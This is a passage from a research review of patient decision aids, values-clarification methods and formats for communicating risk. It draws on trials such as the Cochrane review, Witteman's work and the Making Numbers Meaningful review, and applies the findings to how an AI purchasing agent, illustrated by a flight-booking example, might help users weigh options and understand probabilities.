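| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 | 4,348 |
| Regret about the decision | 1.23 points lower | 3.05 lower to 0.59 higher | 22 | 3,707 |
| Length of consultation, aid used beforehand | 2.97 minutes shorter | 7.84 shorter to 1.90 longer | 5 | 420 |
| Length of consultation, aid used during it | 1.50 minutes longer | 0.79 to 2.20 longer | 8 | 2,702 |

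The reviewers had high certainty in the results for knowledge, accurate risk perception, decisional conflict, passive decision making and regret, but only moderate certainty in the result for how well choices matched people's values. The figures for regret and for aids used before a consultation are compatible with no difference.

A gain of 11.90 points is slightly more than one extra correct answer on a ten-question test. The score for feeling uninformed comes from three statements, so a fall of 10 points is roughly the effect of moving from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" on only one of them. These changes are modest for an individual, but they are averages across many kinds of decision.

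### From 30 people in 100 to about 53

The congruence figure is a ratio, so how many more people a decision aid helps depends on how many would have made a fitting choice without it. Suppose 30 people in 100 make an informed choice that fits their values under usual care. With a decision aid, about 53 would (30 × 1.75), with a confidence interval of 43 to 64.

On these assumptions, an aid would help about 23 more people in every 100 make an informed choice that fits what they want, which is a lot for a leaflet or a video. About 47 would still make a choice that is uninformed or doesn't fit.

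The ratio can't hold for every starting rate. If 50 people in 100 already chose well, the upper end of the interval would imply that 107 in 100 do so with an aid. Aids have less room to improve choices where most people already choose well, which may be true of many everyday purchases.

Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* rates its confidence in this result as moderate because only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to it. The reviewers also couldn't rule out selective reporting in 100 of the trials, where researchers may have published only the favourable outcomes. But the 104 trials added since the previous edition point the same way as the older ones. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* quotes a ratio of 1.3 from a much earlier edition, based on eight trials of aids with an explicit values exercise. So the direction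 of the effect looks fairly secure, but its size looks less certain.

In most of the trials, participants may have known that they had received the aid. Someone who has just worked through a booklet called a decision aid may report feeling well informed partly because the booklet was supposed to inform them. That expectation is less likely to help them answer factual questions correctly, so the knowledge result is more convincing than the results for feeling informed or feeling clear.

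Usual care is also a weak comparison, since it could mean no information at all. Some of the benefit may come from giving people relevant facts, and the pooled results can't separate this from the benefit of helping them weigh those facts. An agent's designer would want to know the difference, because reading facts takes the user much less time than completing an exercise about values. The next section covers studies that compare such exercises directly, which are more useful for this question.

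### No less regret

People who use decision aids don't regret their decisions less, which is surprising if the aids lead more of them to choices that fit their values. One possible explanation is that regret depends largely on how things turn out. A patient who chooses carefully and then suffers a rare side effect may regret the choice anyway. Another is that people who choose without knowing enough may never discover what they missed. The Melbourne traveller, for example, may never learn that the ticket was nonrefundable if they never need to change the flight.

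The reviewers looked at regret mainly as a possible harm. More information could have left people dwelling on the option they gave up, but it didn't increase regret on average.

This suggests that customer satisfaction could be a misleading measure of an agent's success. An agent that helps users form informed preferences might get the same ratings as one that doesn't, because many users of the second would not know what they had missed. To tell the two apart, a company would have to test what users knew when they approved a purchase.

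### Good results, little use

More than 90 clinical guidelines refer to *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, but Stacey and Volk note that clinics kept using few of the aids after their trials ended. *Parental involvement in neonatal decision-making*, a 2026 review about newborn care, found that staff often make little use of aids, or hand them over without a structured explanation or protected time for questions. It recommends specifying who gives parents the aid, when, and what they say.

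An agent could avoid part of this problem because it is already in the conversation when the user makes the choice. Nobody has to remember to fetch a leaflet, and the agent can show two fares side by side in a second. The main constraint is the user's patience. An extra minute and a half is little to ask in a consultation about surgery, but over thirty small holiday bookings it would add up to 45 minutes.

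### Aids built on language models

The Cochrane review's search ended in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so its results come from older kinds of decision aids. Research on aids built on language models is at a much earlier stage.

*An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for young people with this chronic joint disease. Patients answer questions about their treatment preferences, and the tool combines their answers with their medical records and a library of guidelines and studies to propose up to two drug treatment plans. It runs on o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. It makes personal recommendations, whereas NICE's statin aid leaves the choice open.

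Three specialists rated the tool's output for ten real cases. They judged it acceptable in 97% of ratings for safety and 97% for acknowledging what the patient wanted. But only 70% of ratings found the treatment appropriate, and only 60% found the output factually consistent. In three of the five lowest-rated cases, the tool recommended the drug methotrexate to patients who had already taken it. The specialists objected that the tool credited methotrexate alone, when those patients had done well on a combination of drugs.

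The tool's recommendation matched each specialist's in one case out of ten. The specialists matched each other no more often, in one case or none. When experts disagree this much, we can't tell from a mismatch whether the tool made a mistake or picked another reasonable treatment.

The 97% for acknowledging preferences comes from doctors, who judged whether the output took account of the preferences in the ten cases. GPT-5, a language model, had written those preferences, and the study coordinator had checked them. The figure does not measure values congruence, because nobody asked a patient whether the recommended treatment fitted what they wanted.

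Barbaric and colleagues also demonstrated the tool to 34 people, of whom 27 were aged 12 to 18. About two-thirds expected it to make choosing a medicine easier, although 52% answered only "maybe" when asked whether it would help them choose one. Participants said that the questions about preferences prompted them to reflect and could remind them of symptoms to mention to the doctor. One said that the questionnaire made you realise "you haven't really been actively thinking about that", which fits the idea that people construct preferences when asked about them. But participants did not use the tool for a decision of their own, and there was no comparison group. The study therefore shows that young patients find the idea appealing, but it does not show that the tool improves their choices.

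Wider reviews have a similar gap. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) summarises three of them. The first covered 39 publications on AI in planning care with patients, which were too different to give a pooled effect. The second covered 26 studies of users' views. Patients often found AI decision aids understandable and useful, while clinicians worried about outdated information and missing risk factors. The third covered 67 studies of AI that measures or predicts patients' values. Most of those tools tried to predict what patients wanted, and few helped patients reflect on their own priorities.

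Randomised trials of newer digital aids can give firmer evidence, even when the aid doesn't use a language model. *Impact of a Digital Decision Aid When Choosing Between Face-to-Face and Guided Internet-Based Psychological Interventions* (2025) tested a web-based aid with about 150 Chinese-speaking people in Hong Kong who were choosing a form of help for depression. Afterwards, 94% of those who used it said they knew the benefits and harms of each option, compared with 78% of the control group, and 80% said they had enough support and advice to choose, compared with 58%. But the groups did not differ significantly in whether they felt clear about which benefits and risks mattered most to them, or sure of the best choice. One fairly small trial doesn't overturn Cochrane's average, but it suggests that telling people about their options may do little to help them weigh them.

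### From a leaflet to an agent

The knowledge result is the most likely to carry over to agents. It comes from 107 trials, and nothing about it seems specific to medicine. A traveller who sees both fares with their waiting times and refund terms should know more than one who sees only the prices. The improvement in the accuracy of risk perception probably carries over too, when a purchase involves a risk that can be quantified.

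The effect on values congruence is much harder to predict, because a person buying a suitcase has less reason than a patient to think about what matters to them. The trials also can't show whether people would still read the agent's tenth comparison of the afternoon or would start approving whichever option it listed first.

The aids in the Cochrane review were mostly prepared in advance, while people usually deal with an agent by talking to it. The nearest medical equivalent is decision coaching, in which a health professional guides a patient through a decision, and the evidence for it is much weaker. *Decision Coaching for People Making Healthcare Decisions* found seven studies that compared coaching plus written evidence with the written evidence alone, and could not determine whether the coaching improved anything. So there is more evidence for an agent that shows a short, complete comparison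 than for one that relies on conversation, at least until someone tests the two against each other.

Cochrane says decision aids supplement a consultation with a clinician rather than replace it, so a doctor can still correct a patient who misreads the statin aid. An agent's user often has no second adviser. NICE's reviewers can also check the statin aid once for all its readers, but an agent writes a new comparison for each user, so nobody will have checked the refund terms it gives a traveller. The arthritis tool was weakest on factual accuracy, even with a library of guidelines to draw on, so designers should test the accuracy of an agent's comparisons before they rely on the results from medicine.

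## Which exercises help people work out what matters to them?

Values clarification methods are exercises that help people sort out what matters to them in a decision. Trials of these methods provide the best evidence on how much people gain from weighing their options, beyond what they gain from having the facts.

*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes implicit methods from explicit ones. With an implicit method, people only read and think. For example, an agent might describe the 19-hour wait in enough detail for the Melbourne traveller to imagine it, including the closed cafés and the night on a bench. With an explicit method, people also do something, such as filling in a worksheet, moving a slider or talking to someone whose job is to help them work out what matters.

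Nearly every decision aid organises information about benefits and harms, which is already an implicit method. Trials of explicit methods therefore tend to give both groups the facts but only one group the exercise. This tests the effect of weighing benefits and harms better than the Cochrane trials did, because those compared whole decision aids with usual care.

### Nine methods and one plane ticket

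The oldest of these exercises is the list of pros and cons. In July 1772 Benjamin Franklin recommended it to the scientist Joseph Priestley, who was deciding whether to become Lord Shelburne's librarian. Franklin's letter, quoted in the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, describes dividing a sheet of paper into two columns, filling them in over three or four days and then judging where the balance lies. *Clarifying values* (Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues, 2013) reports that 46% of the 61 exercises used in decision aids up to 2011 involved pros and cons.

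Witteman and colleagues list 13 explicit methods. Applied to the Melbourne traveller's ticket, nine of the main ones would look like this:

| Method | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pros and cons | Lists reasons for and against each option, sometimes marking how much each matters | "Saves $90" against "19 hours in an airport" |
| Rating scales | Rates the importance of each feature separately | Price 9 out of 10, waiting 9, refunds 7 |
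| Ranking | Puts the features in order | Waiting, then price, then refunds |
| Allocation of points | Divides a fixed number of points among the features | 40 to price, 40 to waiting, 20 to refunds |
| Best-worst scaling | Picks the most and least important item from a series of small sets | Of price, waiting and legroom, waiting matters most and legroom least |
| Discrete choice experiment | Chooses between invented options several times | $1,150 with a 10-hour wait, or $1,220 with a 4-hour wait? |
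| Adaptive conjoint analysis | Says how strongly they prefer one invented option to another, with each new pair depending on earlier answers | "Slightly prefer the 4-hour wait" |
| Multicriteria decision analysis | Gives each feature a weight, which a formula combines with scores for the real options | Sees which of the available flights fits best |
| Open discussion | Talks about what matters, sometimes with a list of topics | Mentions an early meeting on the day of arrival |

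Rating scales are quick, but the traveller can give everything a 10. Yılmaz and colleagues point out that ratings therefore reveal little about the order of importance. Ranking forces people to choose an order, but it doesn't show how much more one thing matters than another, so waiting might matter slightly more than price or ten times more. People also rank the middle of a long list less reliably than the top and bottom. Allocating a fixed number of points does show how much more one thing matters, because a point given to price can't go to waiting.

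In a discrete choice experiment, researchers infer what people value from the options they choose. Suppose the traveller prefers a $1,190 fare with a 3-hour wait to a $1,100 fare with a 19-hour wait. Avoiding the extra 16 hours is then worth at least $90 to the traveller. If the traveller switches to the $1,100 fare when the other costs $1,300, avoiding those hours is worth less than $200. Together, the two choices show that the traveller values avoiding each hour of waiting at between about $5.60 and $12.50. When the options differ in more features, researchers show more pairs and fit a statistical model to the answers.

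*A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (van Til, Peay and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related exercise, the threshold technique. The questioner changes one feature of one option, step by step, until the person switches to the other option. The technique suits a choice that depends on a single trade-off, as many purchases do.

### Three flights and a near tie

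Multicriteria decision analysis adds a calculation. Suppose the agent finds three flights. Flight A costs $1,100, has a 19-hour wait and is nonrefundable. Flight B costs $1,190, has a 3-hour wait and is nonrefundable. Flight C costs $1,250, has a 7-hour wait and is fully refundable.

The agent starts by scoring each flight on each feature, giving 100 to the best of the three, 0 to the worst, and a proportional score to anything in between. The cheapest flight costs $150 less than the most expensive one, and Flight B costs $60 less, so Flight B scores 40 on price.

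The traveller then supplies the weights. One good procedure is swing weighting, in which people judge how much they value going from the worst level of a feature to the best. The traveller compares saving $150, avoiding 16 hours of waiting, and gaining the right to a refund, then gives 100 points to the improvement that matters most and scores the others against it. If saving the money and avoiding the wait get 100 points each and the refund gets 50, dividing each score by the total of 250 gives weights of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20.

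Each flight's total is the sum of its scores multiplied by their weights:

total = (price weight × price score) + (waiting weight × waiting score) + (refund weight × refund score)

For Flight B, that is (0.40 × 40) + (0.40 × 100) + (0.20 × 0) = 56. The last column below shows the result if the traveller gives refunds 70 points instead of 50, which changes the weights to about 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26.

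| Flight | Price (score) | Wait (score) | Refund (score) | Total with refunds at 50 points | Total with refunds at 70 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,100 (100) | 19 hours (0) | None (0) | 40 | 37 |
| B | $1,190 (40) | 3 hours (100) | None (0) | **56** | 52 |
| C | $1,250 (0) | 7 hours (75) | Full (100) | 50 | **54** |

Flight B wins if refunds get 50 points, Flight C wins if they get 70, and the two tie at 65. Few people could say confidently whether refunds deserve 50 points or 70. An agent that announced "Flight B is your best match" would hide how close the result was. It would be more useful to say that B and C are nearly tied and that the choice depends on the refund, then ask how likely the trip is to change. The traveller can probably answer that more easily than a question about points.

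The weights also make sense only for a particular range. If the agent adds a flight costing $1,700, with a 3-hour wait and no refund, nobody should want it, since Flight B is the same but cheaper. But prices now span $600, so the price scores of A, B and C become 100, 85 and 75. If the agent keeps the original weights, adding this flight puts Flight C ahead of Flight B, by 80 to 74. Swing weighting avoids this if the traveller reassigns the points, because saving $600 deserves more points than saving $150. A general question such as "how important is price to you?" does not prevent the problem.

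Adding up scores also assumes that a strength can make up for a weakness, which Fagerlin and colleagues call a compensatory rule. Someone who cannot spend a night in an airport at any price should be able to say so, and the agent should then drop Flight A before calculating anything. Van Til and colleagues note that the features must not overlap. If the agent scored both waiting time and total journey time, it would count the waiting time twice.

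### One more person in 25

Witteman and colleagues' 2021 review found 33 articles reporting trials of 43 explicit methods for helping people work out what matters to them. Across the 11 trials that measured it, people who did an exercise were 4 percentage points less likely to make a choice that conflicted with their stated values (95% confidence interval 2 to 6), or about one fewer person in 25. Decisional conflict was also lower, by 0.20 standard deviations (0.11 to 0.29) across 14 trials. That is roughly 3 points on the 100-point scale, based on the standard deviation of about 14 points in Yılmaz and colleagues' trial.

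These gains are small, and they can't be subtracted from Cochrane's larger estimate, because the trials behind that estimate had a different comparison group and often also counted whether the choice was informed. But they fit the idea that much of a decision aid's benefit comes from telling people the facts.

Multicriteria decision analysis did better on values congruence than the other types of method, but the types did not clearly differ on decisional conflict. The ranking could easily change because it rests on only 11 trials split among the types, and individual trials of decision analysis had mixed results. According to Witteman and colleagues' summaries, Bekker and colleagues found in 2004 that decision analysis helped 106 pregnant women make more informed decisions about prenatal diagnosis, while a 2015 trial with 407 parents deciding about flu vaccination found no effect on congruence.

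Five studies compared explicit methods directly with each other. Methods that showed people how well each option fitted their stated values had somewhat better results, including on congruence, and participants preferred them. Across all the trials, however, the reviewers found no significant difference between methods that do this and methods that don't.

Van Til and colleagues, who reviewed 50 studies of quantitative exercises, are more sceptical and called the evidence on effectiveness "sparse and mixed". Only 13 of the studies were experiments, and of the seven that compared decisional conflict with a control group's, three found less conflict than after an implicit method or educational material. The review could not conclude that giving people more feedback about their preferences makes their choices more congruent. The studies differed too much for their results to be pooled, so the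 review doesn't refute the earlier one. Still, the case for showing people the best-fitting option rests mainly on a few direct comparisons.

The choice of exercise can also affect what people say matters to them. In trials about bowel cancer screening, people who did a discrete choice experiment and people who rated and ranked the features differed in which feature of a test they called most important. The exercises didn't change how many intended to be screened. This resembles the case of the students who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. An agent therefore shouldn't treat the weights from a single exercise as fixed facts about the user. Fagerlin and colleagues describe men with early prostate cancer who had already talked to two specialists. Nearly all of them changed which features they said affected their decision within the few hours it took to use a decision aid.

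### Death or a colostomy

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a hypothetical choice between two treatments for colon cancer. *Colostomy Is Better Than Death* (Witteman, Ubel and colleagues, 2010) used a version in which both treatments cure 80% of patients without complications. With the first treatment, the remaining 20% of patients die, while with the second, 16% die and 4% survive with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. An earlier version, in *Can avoidance of complications lead to biased healthcare decisions?* (Amsterlaw, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2006), had four complications with a 1% chance each.

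The scenario makes it easy to spot when people's choices don't match their stated preferences. Someone who would rather live with a colostomy than die should choose the treatment with fewer deaths, but about a quarter of the people who say they have this preference choose the treatment with more deaths.

Witteman, Julien and colleagues (2020), in *What Helps People Make Values-Congruent Medical Decisions?*, tested 11 ways of reducing mismatches between people's choices and their values in six online experiments with 6,694 adults in the United States. Pros and cons lists and rating scales lowered decisional conflict but did not make choices more congruent with people's values. Strategies that used a mathematical model to show people which option matched what they cared about improved congruence, and they also reduced decisional conflict in the experiments that measured it. The 2021 review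 reports both benefits for one exercise in which people allocate points.

A short list of pros and cons before each purchase might therefore make an agent's users more confident without improving what they buy.

The researchers used imaginary patients and an imaginary cancer for ethical reasons, because they suspected that some of the strategies would lead to worse decisions. People facing a real operation might behave differently. In the 2021 review, 42% of the trials shared this limitation of using hypothetical choices, although the reviewers found no difference between those trials and the ones with real decisions.

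Whether a choice counts as a mismatch also depends on how the preference question is worded. In the 2010 experiment, researchers asked some of the 1,656 participants whether they would rather die or have a colostomy, and asked the others whether they would rather have a 4% chance of dying or a 4% chance of a colostomy. In the first group, 20% preferred death but 41% then chose the treatment with more deaths, so at least 21% went against their stated preference. In the second group, 31% preferred the chance of death and 36% chose the treatment with more deaths, so at least 5% went against theirs.

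So part of the apparent inconsistency came from the way researchers had asked about values. People seem to weigh a small chance of an outcome differently from a certain outcome. But the question about 4% chances was almost the same as the treatment choice, so the answers may have matched more closely partly because people give similar answers to similar questions.

### Twelve pairs of treatments

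Yılmaz and colleagues tested an adaptive conjoint exercise that makes no recommendation. They asked 282 people in the Netherlands who had experience of a cancer other than lung cancer to imagine having an early lung tumour, for which surgery and a precisely targeted form of radiotherapy offered about the same chance of survival. Everyone read the same information. One group then did no exercise, one ranked six features of the treatments, and one did the conjoint exercise.

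People in the conjoint group saw 12 pairs of unnamed treatments. For example, one treatment might have several severe side effects but a high certainty of success, and the other almost no side effects but a low certainty. For each pair, they marked on a nine-point scale how strongly they preferred one to the other. Afterwards they saw which features had mattered most in their answers, but not which treatment their answers favoured.

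The groups did not differ in decisional conflict or in how clear people felt about their values. There was little room for improvement, because people who only read the information already scored 82 out of 100 for clarity. But the odds that someone's preferred treatment matched their top priority were more than twice as high after the conjoint task as with no exercise, and nearly twice as high as after ranking.

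That result is weaker than it looks. The researchers devised their measure of congruence after collecting the data, and they identified people's priorities from the ranking in two of the groups but from the 12 comparisons in the conjoint group. In each comparison, the treatment on the left stood for radiotherapy and the one on the right for surgery, although participants couldn't see the names. The conjoint group had therefore practised something very like the final choice, and the researchers judged that choice against priorities drawn from the practice.

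The effect of the conjoint task also depended on how good people thought they were with numbers. Those who were less confident had less decisional conflict and felt clearer after the task than after no exercise, while the reverse was true for those who considered themselves good with numbers. This analysis was unplanned and needs repeating, but it suggests that comparing whole options might help people who struggle with lists of features.

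### Does the best method win by definition?

Multicriteria decision analysis has a built-in advantage in these trials. The person states some values, and a formula calculates which option fits them and shows the person the result. If researchers then use the same values to judge whether the choice was congruent, the choice of anyone who follows the recommendation automatically counts as congruent. Witteman and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 review that the method's lead may reflect this similarity between the process and the outcome.

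The method is still useful despite the objection, because a traveller who has thought carefully about three features may still be bad at combining them, and a formula can do that reliably. But a high congruence score doesn't show whether the weights were any good. If the traveller gives refunds 50 points after two seconds' thought and then buys Flight B on the agent's recommendation, the purchase will be perfectly congruent with a number the traveller barely considered. Many exercises also use a fixed list of features, so a person whose main concern isn't on the list can get a recommendation that ignores it.

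Researchers can make the test fairer by asking about values separately, before the exercise, or by using outcomes that the formula doesn't determine, such as regret. In one of the trials that Witteman and colleagues reviewed, people who had done an exercise regretted their decision less, but the difference appeared only after a year, when many researchers would have stopped measuring.

### Jam, courses and posters

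All these methods assume that thinking about one's reasons helps, but Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that it can hinder. Forty-nine students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. According to the MIT Press Reader, students who had first written down why they liked or disliked each jam barely agreed with expert tasters (a correlation of 0.11), while students who had written about something unrelated agreed fairly well (0.55).

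In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Both those who analysed their reasons and those who evaluated every attribute of every course made choices that agreed less with expert opinion. The result for the second group is especially relevant to rating exercises. Wilson and Schooler suggest that judging many attributes makes the options seem more alike.

People don't have to like the jam that experts like, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used people's own later satisfaction as the standard in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*. Forty-three female students looked at five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the students wrote down what they liked and disliked about each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each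 student then took a poster home.

Only one of the 21 students in the comparison group took a humorous poster, compared with eight of the 22 who had written down their reasons. When a researcher phoned about three and a half weeks later, the students who had written down their reasons were less satisfied with their posters, though both groups had liked their posters equally when they chose them. Wilson and colleagues think that people name the features that are easiest to put into words, choose based on those features, and later return to their original feelings.

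These are small studies of students. The MIT Press Reader also notes that most of the jam tasters gave their reasons only after trying all five, by which time they may have mixed up the flavours. Psychologists have tested the related but bolder idea that people choose better when distracted than when they deliberate. In an early experiment, 60% of distracted people picked the best of four cars, against 25% of those who deliberated. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, report repeated failures to reproduce this effect, and an experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage either. Those failures undermine the general claim that thinking is bad for decisions, but they don't settle the narrower claim that explaining a matter of taste can change it for the worse.

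The narrower claim is plausible because of the kind of choice involved. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* (2020) argues that deliberation does harm when a person's immediate feeling is already a good guide, as it is for a poster whose only purpose is to please its owner. A flight's price, waiting time and refund terms, by contrast, are easy to put into words, and no one has an immediate feeling about a refund policy. A coat falls in between, since its warmth and price are easy to discuss but its look is not.

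Medical research has found little evidence that such exercises backfire. None of the 13 trials that Fagerlin and colleagues reviewed in 2013 suggested that adding an exercise made outcomes worse.

### When discussion causes distress

In a later trial, in 2018, Epstein and colleagues tested a discussion of end-of-life care with 99 people who had advanced gastrointestinal cancer. Witteman and colleagues report that the discussion improved communication about future care but increased distress, and that it had no effect on decisional conflict or well-being. Facing a painful subject may leave someone better prepared for it, so distress isn't always a sign of failure. But the people running the exercise need to be able to respond to that distress, and an agent that asks a user what matters most at the end of life may not be able to.

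Open discussion had good results in a study of 894 women choosing a treatment for heavy periods (Kennedy et al., 2002). Information alone did not change which treatments the women had, but adding a discussion of what mattered to them led to less use of a more invasive treatment, greater satisfaction and lower costs. Overall, though, Witteman and colleagues found that trials of open discussion did not show strong results. They suggest that an unhurried, high-quality conversation may be hard to achieve in practice.

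### A two-minute exercise

Most of the exercises in van Til and colleagues' review were digital (40 of the 50 studies), and patients could do many of them alone. Some took three minutes or less, and others took half an hour or longer. Users were generally positive, and complained mainly about complexity and unclear instructions. These studies of medical tools offer only indirect evidence about whether an agent can run such an exercise in conversation, and whether people then buy things that suit them better.

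Unlike a leaflet, an agent can do the calculation in the background and ask only about what would change the result. For the Melbourne flights, it could begin by asking whether the traveller would rule anything out, such as a night in the airport. If the traveller rules out Flight A, the agent would show B and C with their prices, waits and refund terms, and ask whether anything else matters. That last question is worth the few seconds it takes because it lets the traveller add something the agent left off its list, such as an early meeting.

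The remaining trade-off is that Flight C costs $60 more and adds four hours of waiting, but is fully refundable. The agent could ask, "Is being able to cancel worth $60 and four extra hours to you?" This borrows from the threshold technique, but it uses the actual difference between two tickets, so the traveller doesn't have to invent a number for how much refunds matter. If the traveller hesitates, the agent can ask how likely the trip is to change. It should also explain its recommendation in a way the traveller can correct, such as "I'd suggest B, because you said you're almost certain to travel."

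If one flight ranks first under any weights the user might reasonably give, the agent can skip the exercise and show the facts. If someone is choosing a poster, or a coat for its looks, the agent should show pictures and let the person pick without asking why.

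## How should an agent state risks and chances?

Travellers need to know some chances, such as how often passengers miss a tight connection or have to cancel a trip. An agent can state the same chance truthfully in many ways, and people react differently depending on which it uses.

In 1995, media reports and letters to doctors in the UK warned that a newer type of contraceptive pill increased the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking the pill, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions, as Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014) recount in *Words or numbers?* The warning was accurate, but the risk had doubled from a very low level, adding about 14 cases per 100,000 women.

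### One risk, stated ten ways

Trevena, Bonner and colleagues (2021), in *Current Challenges When Using Numbers in Patient Decision Aids*, imagine a disease that kills 5 in 100 people in a certain group over the next year. With treatment, it kills 4 in 100. An adviser could describe the benefit as:

- an absolute reduction: 5% − 4% = 1 percentage point, or 1 fewer death per 100 people
- a relative reduction: 1 ÷ 5 = 20% fewer deaths
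- a number needed to treat: 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 people treated to prevent one death

All three are correct, but the relative reduction leaves out how common the deaths were to begin with. A treatment that cuts deaths from 50 to 40 in 100 also achieves a 20% reduction, and so does one that cuts them from 5 to 4 in 100,000.

The table below states the same example in ten ways. The last column gives each one's usual effect on readers, according to Trevena and colleagues and to Making Numbers Meaningful, a large systematic review of experiments on presenting health numbers to the public.

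| Format | The example | Usual effect on readers |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% die within a year | Seems about as large as 5 in 100 |
| Frequency | 5 in 100 die within a year | Easy to compare with another number out of 100 |
| 1 in X | 1 in 20 die within a year | Seems larger than 5%, and is hard to compare |
| Word | "Common", the European Commission's label for a 5% side effect | Readers imagine very different numbers, mostly too high |
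| Gain frame | 95 in 100 survive the year | Death may seem less likely |
| Icon array | 100 figures, 5 of them coloured | Seems no larger than the number alone, and sometimes smaller |
| Pair of rates | 5 in 100 die without treatment, 4 in 100 with it | Shows the benefit and the risk that remains |
| Absolute reduction | 1 fewer death per 100 people | The benefit seems smaller than "20%" suggests |
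| Relative reduction | 20% fewer deaths | The treatment seems more effective, and more people intend to take it |
| Number needed to treat | Treat 100 people to prevent 1 death | Many readers misunderstand it |

### Remembering, feeling and doing

The probability part of Making Numbers Meaningful covers 316 papers published up to 2020. The reviewers divided them into 1,119 findings, each comparing formats on one outcome. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) compares these findings with 35 recommendations published in 2021 by IPDAS, the group behind the checklist for decision aids.

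The review found strong evidence for using graphics that show the whole group, such as icon arrays, and for keeping the same denominator throughout. It also found strong evidence against stating chances in words, in 1-in-X formats or as relative risks, all of which can make a risk or benefit look bigger. The evidence was weaker for advice about putting numbers in context or labelling them as good or bad. Nothing in the review contradicted the IPDAS advice, and both groups of researchers agree that no single format is best for every situation.

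The best format for stating a risk depends on whether the aim is to improve understanding, perception or behaviour, because a format can improve one while making another worse. "Heart age", for example, converts a person's risk of heart disease into an age, so a 50-year-old might learn that they have the heart of a 60-year-old. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, by Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people remembered their heart age better than a percentage but found it less credible. Heart age also made people at low risk overestimate their risk, and it did not make participants more inclined to see a doctor or change their habits.

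Most experiments measured immediate reactions. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) count 282 findings about how large or worrying a single risk seemed, but only 67 about what people did or intended to do. Only three techniques had at least moderate evidence of changing behaviour or intentions: 1-in-X numbers, anecdotes, and describing an outcome as a gain or a loss. None of them gives the reader more information about the size of the risk, so an agent meant to inform should be careful with all three.

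### "Rare" can mean anything from 0% to 80%

In 1998 the European Commission published guidelines that gave drug leaflets a fixed vocabulary for side effects, with a range of probabilities for each word. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, pooled studies in which members of the public put their own numbers on such words:

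| Word | The Commission's meaning | Average estimate | Range of individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% | 0% to 80% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 18% | 0% to 90% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 59% | 10% to 100% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 5% to 100% |

On average, people took "rare" to mean a risk at least 100 times higher than the Commission intended, and they hardly distinguished "common" from "very common". Everyday words did no better. People took "unlikely" to mean 18% on average, but individual answers ranged from 0% to 85%. An agent might write "a delay is unlikely" for a 5% risk, and the user might read it as 40%.

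Büchter and colleagues reviewed ten randomised trials in which people read the same drug leaflet with side effects described in either words or numbers. When the side effect was "common", people who read the word gave probability estimates about 35 percentage points higher than people who read the number. When it was "rare", the gap was 10 points. People who read words were also less willing to take the drug, by 0.9 points on a six-point scale for common side effects. Even among people who read a number, only 9% to 50%, depending on the trial, gave the correct probability afterwards.

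Two groups of British researchers ran all ten trials, nearly always with imaginary illnesses. They tested only the Commission's vocabulary, so the trials don't rule out a better set of words. But Büchter and colleagues mention a study in which the phrases patients gave the lowest numbers were "almost never" and "rarely", and even those averaged 9.9% and 7.5%. There may be no word that most people would read as 1 in 1,000.

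An agent could write "rare (about 1 in 1,000)", but the evidence on combining words with numbers is mixed. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested 1,202 people on expert judgements outside medicine and found that numbers, with or without words, conveyed the intended meaning better than words alone. Bonner and colleagues warn that in some newer studies the combination led people to overestimate risks. Since the number conveys most of the meaning, the safest course is to leave the word out. Few users are likely to object, since most people in 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed preferred numbers, alone or with words.

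### Twenty per cent of what?

*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on how people judge the difference between two risks. People saw a treatment as more effective, and were more inclined to take it, when they read the relative risk reduction than when they read the absolute one. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions*, which reports a trial about statins, cites earlier systematic reviews with the same result.

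*A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* uses breast screening as an example. Saying that mammograms reduce the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25% makes screening sound very effective. The same data mean that 1 fewer woman in 1,000 dies of the disease, which implies a fall from 4 deaths to 3. A woman could reasonably want screening given either version, but she needs the second to know how much she stands to gain.

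Giving the starting risk alongside a relative reduction isn't enough, according to Trevena and colleagues. Readers told that 4 women in 1,000 die without screening, and that screening reduces this by 25%, could work out the new risk, but many won't. It is better to give both risks, 4 in 1,000 without screening and 3 in 1,000 with it, and the difference, 1 in 1,000.

Mixing formats can mislead more than using one poor format throughout. Trevena and colleagues cite a review of US guidelines on cancer screening and prevention, many of which gave benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute terms. This makes the benefits look large and the harms small. Salespeople can do the same with money, and so might an agent that says insurance "cuts your losses by 80%" but costs "only $4 a day". The user needs the total premium and the total payout.

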